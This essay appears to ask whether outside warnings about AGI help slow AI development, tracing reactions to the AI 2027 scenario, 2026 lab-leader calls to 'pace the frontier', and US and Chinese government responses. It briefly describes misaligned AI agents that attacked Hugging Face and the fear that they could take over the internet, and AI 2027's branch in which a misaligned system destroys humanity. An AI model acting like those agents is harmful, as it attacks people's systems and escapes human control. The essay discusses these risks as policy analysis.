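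This depends on newly convinced people wanting restraint. People can agree that AGI is near but disagree about what to do, and a few who decide to race can undo the restraint of many. Suppose ten governments hear a warning and each independently has a 90% chance of choosing caution. The chance that all ten do so is only 35%. Each would need a 99% chance of choosing caution for the chance that all ten do to reach 90%.

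The odds are much better when a majority can bind everyone else. If six out of ten are enough and each has a 90% chance of agreeing, the chance of success is 99.8%. A majority of legislators can bind companies, but no majority of governments can force China or the United States to stop. Broad persuasion is therefore much more likely to achieve a national law than a worldwide slowdown.

### What Vance took from AI 2027

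*AI 2027*, a scenario published online in April 2025, offers a rare chance to see how a senior official reacted to a warning from outside the labs. Its authors included Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had risked most of his family's wealth when he left OpenAI. The scenario describes an American company, "OpenBrain", racing a Chinese one to build AI that can do AI research. In one branch, nobody stops a misaligned system and it destroys humanity. In another, the American government concentrates the country's computing power in OpenBrain, which slows down enough to make its AI safe. Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote in a footnote that they were making a prediction and hoped it would not come true.

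Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look*, a report on a later plan from the same group. Vance told *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read "the paper of the guy that you had on", meaning a previous guest on Douthat's podcast. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, but he worried that if America paused and China did not, Americans could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

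A critic of *AI 2027* took this as proof that the scenario had failed entirely if it was meant to make "the White House's point man on AI" take a pause seriously. The critic blamed the plot, which is driven mostly by the rivalry with China. The Chinese AI is always misaligned while the American one might not be, so a reader who wants safety and a reader who wants America to win end up supporting the same company. A defender of the scenario replied that whether the first superintelligence is aligned matters more than who builds it, and that a Chinese monopolist would probably build a misaligned one too. The critic answered that a scenario meant to convince readers of this should not have made an arms race its main conflict.

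Another commenter took the opposite view of Vance's answer, arguing that American policymakers had spent more than a decade thinking about competition with China and would think about any new technology the same way. To this commenter, getting a vice president to treat a pause as even conceivable, because AI might escape human control, seemed an immensely good result for one piece of writing.

Vance's words don't settle the dispute. He neither rejected nor supported a pause, and he had worried about rivals before the scenario appeared. In February 2025 he told the AI Action Summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", and warned about authoritarian regimes using AI. Douthat's question referred to an arms race that Vance had already brought up, so Vance may have kept worrying about China despite *AI 2027*, not because of it. The critic's phrase about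 a "point man" came straight after the quotation from Vance and most likely refers to him rather than to a separate White House adviser such as David Sacks, whose criticisms of AI companies in late 2026 concerned a different proposal.

Vance did ask whether China would also hold back, which decides the calculation above. Kokotajlo, Larsen and four co-authors addressed this question in their new plan in July 2026, which proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 through a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. AI companies would disclose everything except their model weights so that outsiders could check their work. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was worth recommending what would actually be good, even to an audience that would probably not listen.

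### Lab employees and leaders call for a slower pace

By then people inside the labs were making similar appeals. On July 28, 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 when the programmer Simon Willison described it on his blog. The signers included Amodei, Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki.

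In their open letter, frontier lab employees asked the American government to support international work on technical and political ways to control the pace of automated AI development. As the blogger thezvi pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they were asking it to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that they were cautious because no lab could risk slowing down alone.

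On September 12, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. He argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer because it was helping to build its successors. He also wrote that the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had behaved like a fanatical collective. He feared that this collective could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months if it became more capable and stayed as misaligned. He proposed outside evaluators inside every frontier company, coordination among companies in democracies, and then coordination with authoritarian governments.

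Amodei wrote that earlier calls for a pause, going back to a 2023 open letter, had "made little sense" at the time. He thought the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones, so he could not see what anyone would do with the extra time. By his own account, then, he changed his mind because of the technology rather than three years of outsiders' warnings.

Altman agreed within hours, and Hassabis and Musk backed the general direction. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Eight days later, according to Stan (2026) in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow AI and basing the complaint on the companies' public statements. Independent researchers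 can call for the same slowdown together without this risk because they don't compete with each other in the AI market.

The leaders repeated their appeals on November 30, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's launch. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a federal law requiring risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators and limits on the pace of AI. One limit would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop the next one, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). That same day, Altman and Brockman published their proposal to limit how far superintelligence may surpass people. Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI, Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports.

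Amodei still called for both caution and competition. He rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and he wanted America to keep its export controls on China. An official who listens only to Amodei will hear that AI is dangerous and that America must stay ahead.

### How the American and Chinese governments responded

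President Trump opposed slowing down from the start. The day after Amodei's first essay, he blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that would not happen, though he did not rule out guardrails (Duster, 2026, *Trump warns against slowing down AI*). On September 14 he dismissed the push for regulation, saying all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*). That month he also told a conference by phone that fears of an AI takeover were a "hoax". At the end of September the labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves.

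He softened a little after the Democrats won the midterm elections. In November he told CBS "I don't mind guardrails", but he refused to let rules put America in "a deep second position" behind China. Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* quotes his reasoning: "If we don't have it, China's going to have it." Vance had raised the same worry in 2025, but with some doubt.

Officials had already restrained AI companies over particular models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged that it had similar capabilities. The administration refused to slow the field but was willing to hold back individual products, which suggests that test results influence it more than forecasts do.

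In September Trump and Xi also agreed to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting serious incidents. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, so the name doesn't imply an official belief in superintelligence. The Chinese statement calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

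Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for closer coordination so that AI "always remains under human control", in the words of Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump told the summit that AI was almost entirely positive but needed care, and that America would not permit "globalist" regulation of it, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. Afterwards Bessent said the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That agreement does not limit how fast companies develop AI. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened the rules on remote access to advanced chips, and China had objected.

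The warnings of 2026 did not bring about a slowdown. By early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had passed no new law. There is also no clear sign that the warnings sped up the race. American officials already feared losing to China, and the new chip rules continued an old policy. Xi's remarks are mildly reassuring about the fear that talk of AGI would set China racing, though a government can publicly call for human control while privately speeding up development.

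### Whether outsiders still have something to add

The leaders' appeals revive the already-public argument in a new form. Their earlier statements had made it pointless for outsiders to announce that AGI might be near. Now the leaders also say that AGI is dangerous to the people building it, which was the message outsiders were supposed to supply.

But a competitor who asks for limits on everyone may be protecting his lead. Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", since large labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance more easily than small ones. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected from the opposite side that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, so it should not set the pace. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused technology companies of having long said one thing while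 paying lobbyists to do the opposite, citing OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory audits.

The most convincing evidence of Amodei's sincerity would be a sacrifice that his rivals did not have to match. He announced one on November 30, when he said that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* asks how anyone outside the company could verify this, since nobody else saw the original date and Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is good enough. Anthropic probably did move the date, because it had disclosed a delay of more than a month in an October prospectus, where a false statement to investors carries legal risk. The post accepts this but notes that Anthropic kept shipping products on time.

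The appeals did not obviously frighten investors either. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on November 19. The shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, though index funds also had to buy them that day. If warnings from chief executives cost their companies little, listeners have less reason to treat them as admissions against the companies' interests.

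An independent evaluator could confirm whether Anthropic really paused, which a critic could not do even with a reputation for honesty. Amodei has invited evaluators in and wants the law to require every frontier company to do the same. Outsiders can also say that the leaders' remedies are too weak. AI safety experts told Common Dreams that Amodei's proposal would not stop the most dangerous advances, and Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligence outright. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objected to Anthropic's whole strategy of leading the field to raise its safety standards, because it encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well. Amodei concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field".

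Independent support helps most with officials who doubt the warnings. When Trump calls the danger a hoax, a scientist with nothing to sell may be more persuasive than Altman. But Bessent can believe the warnings and still refuse to slow down because he expects China to carry on. An outsider's honesty gives him no information about China, so he would need a way to check what is happening in Chinese data centres.
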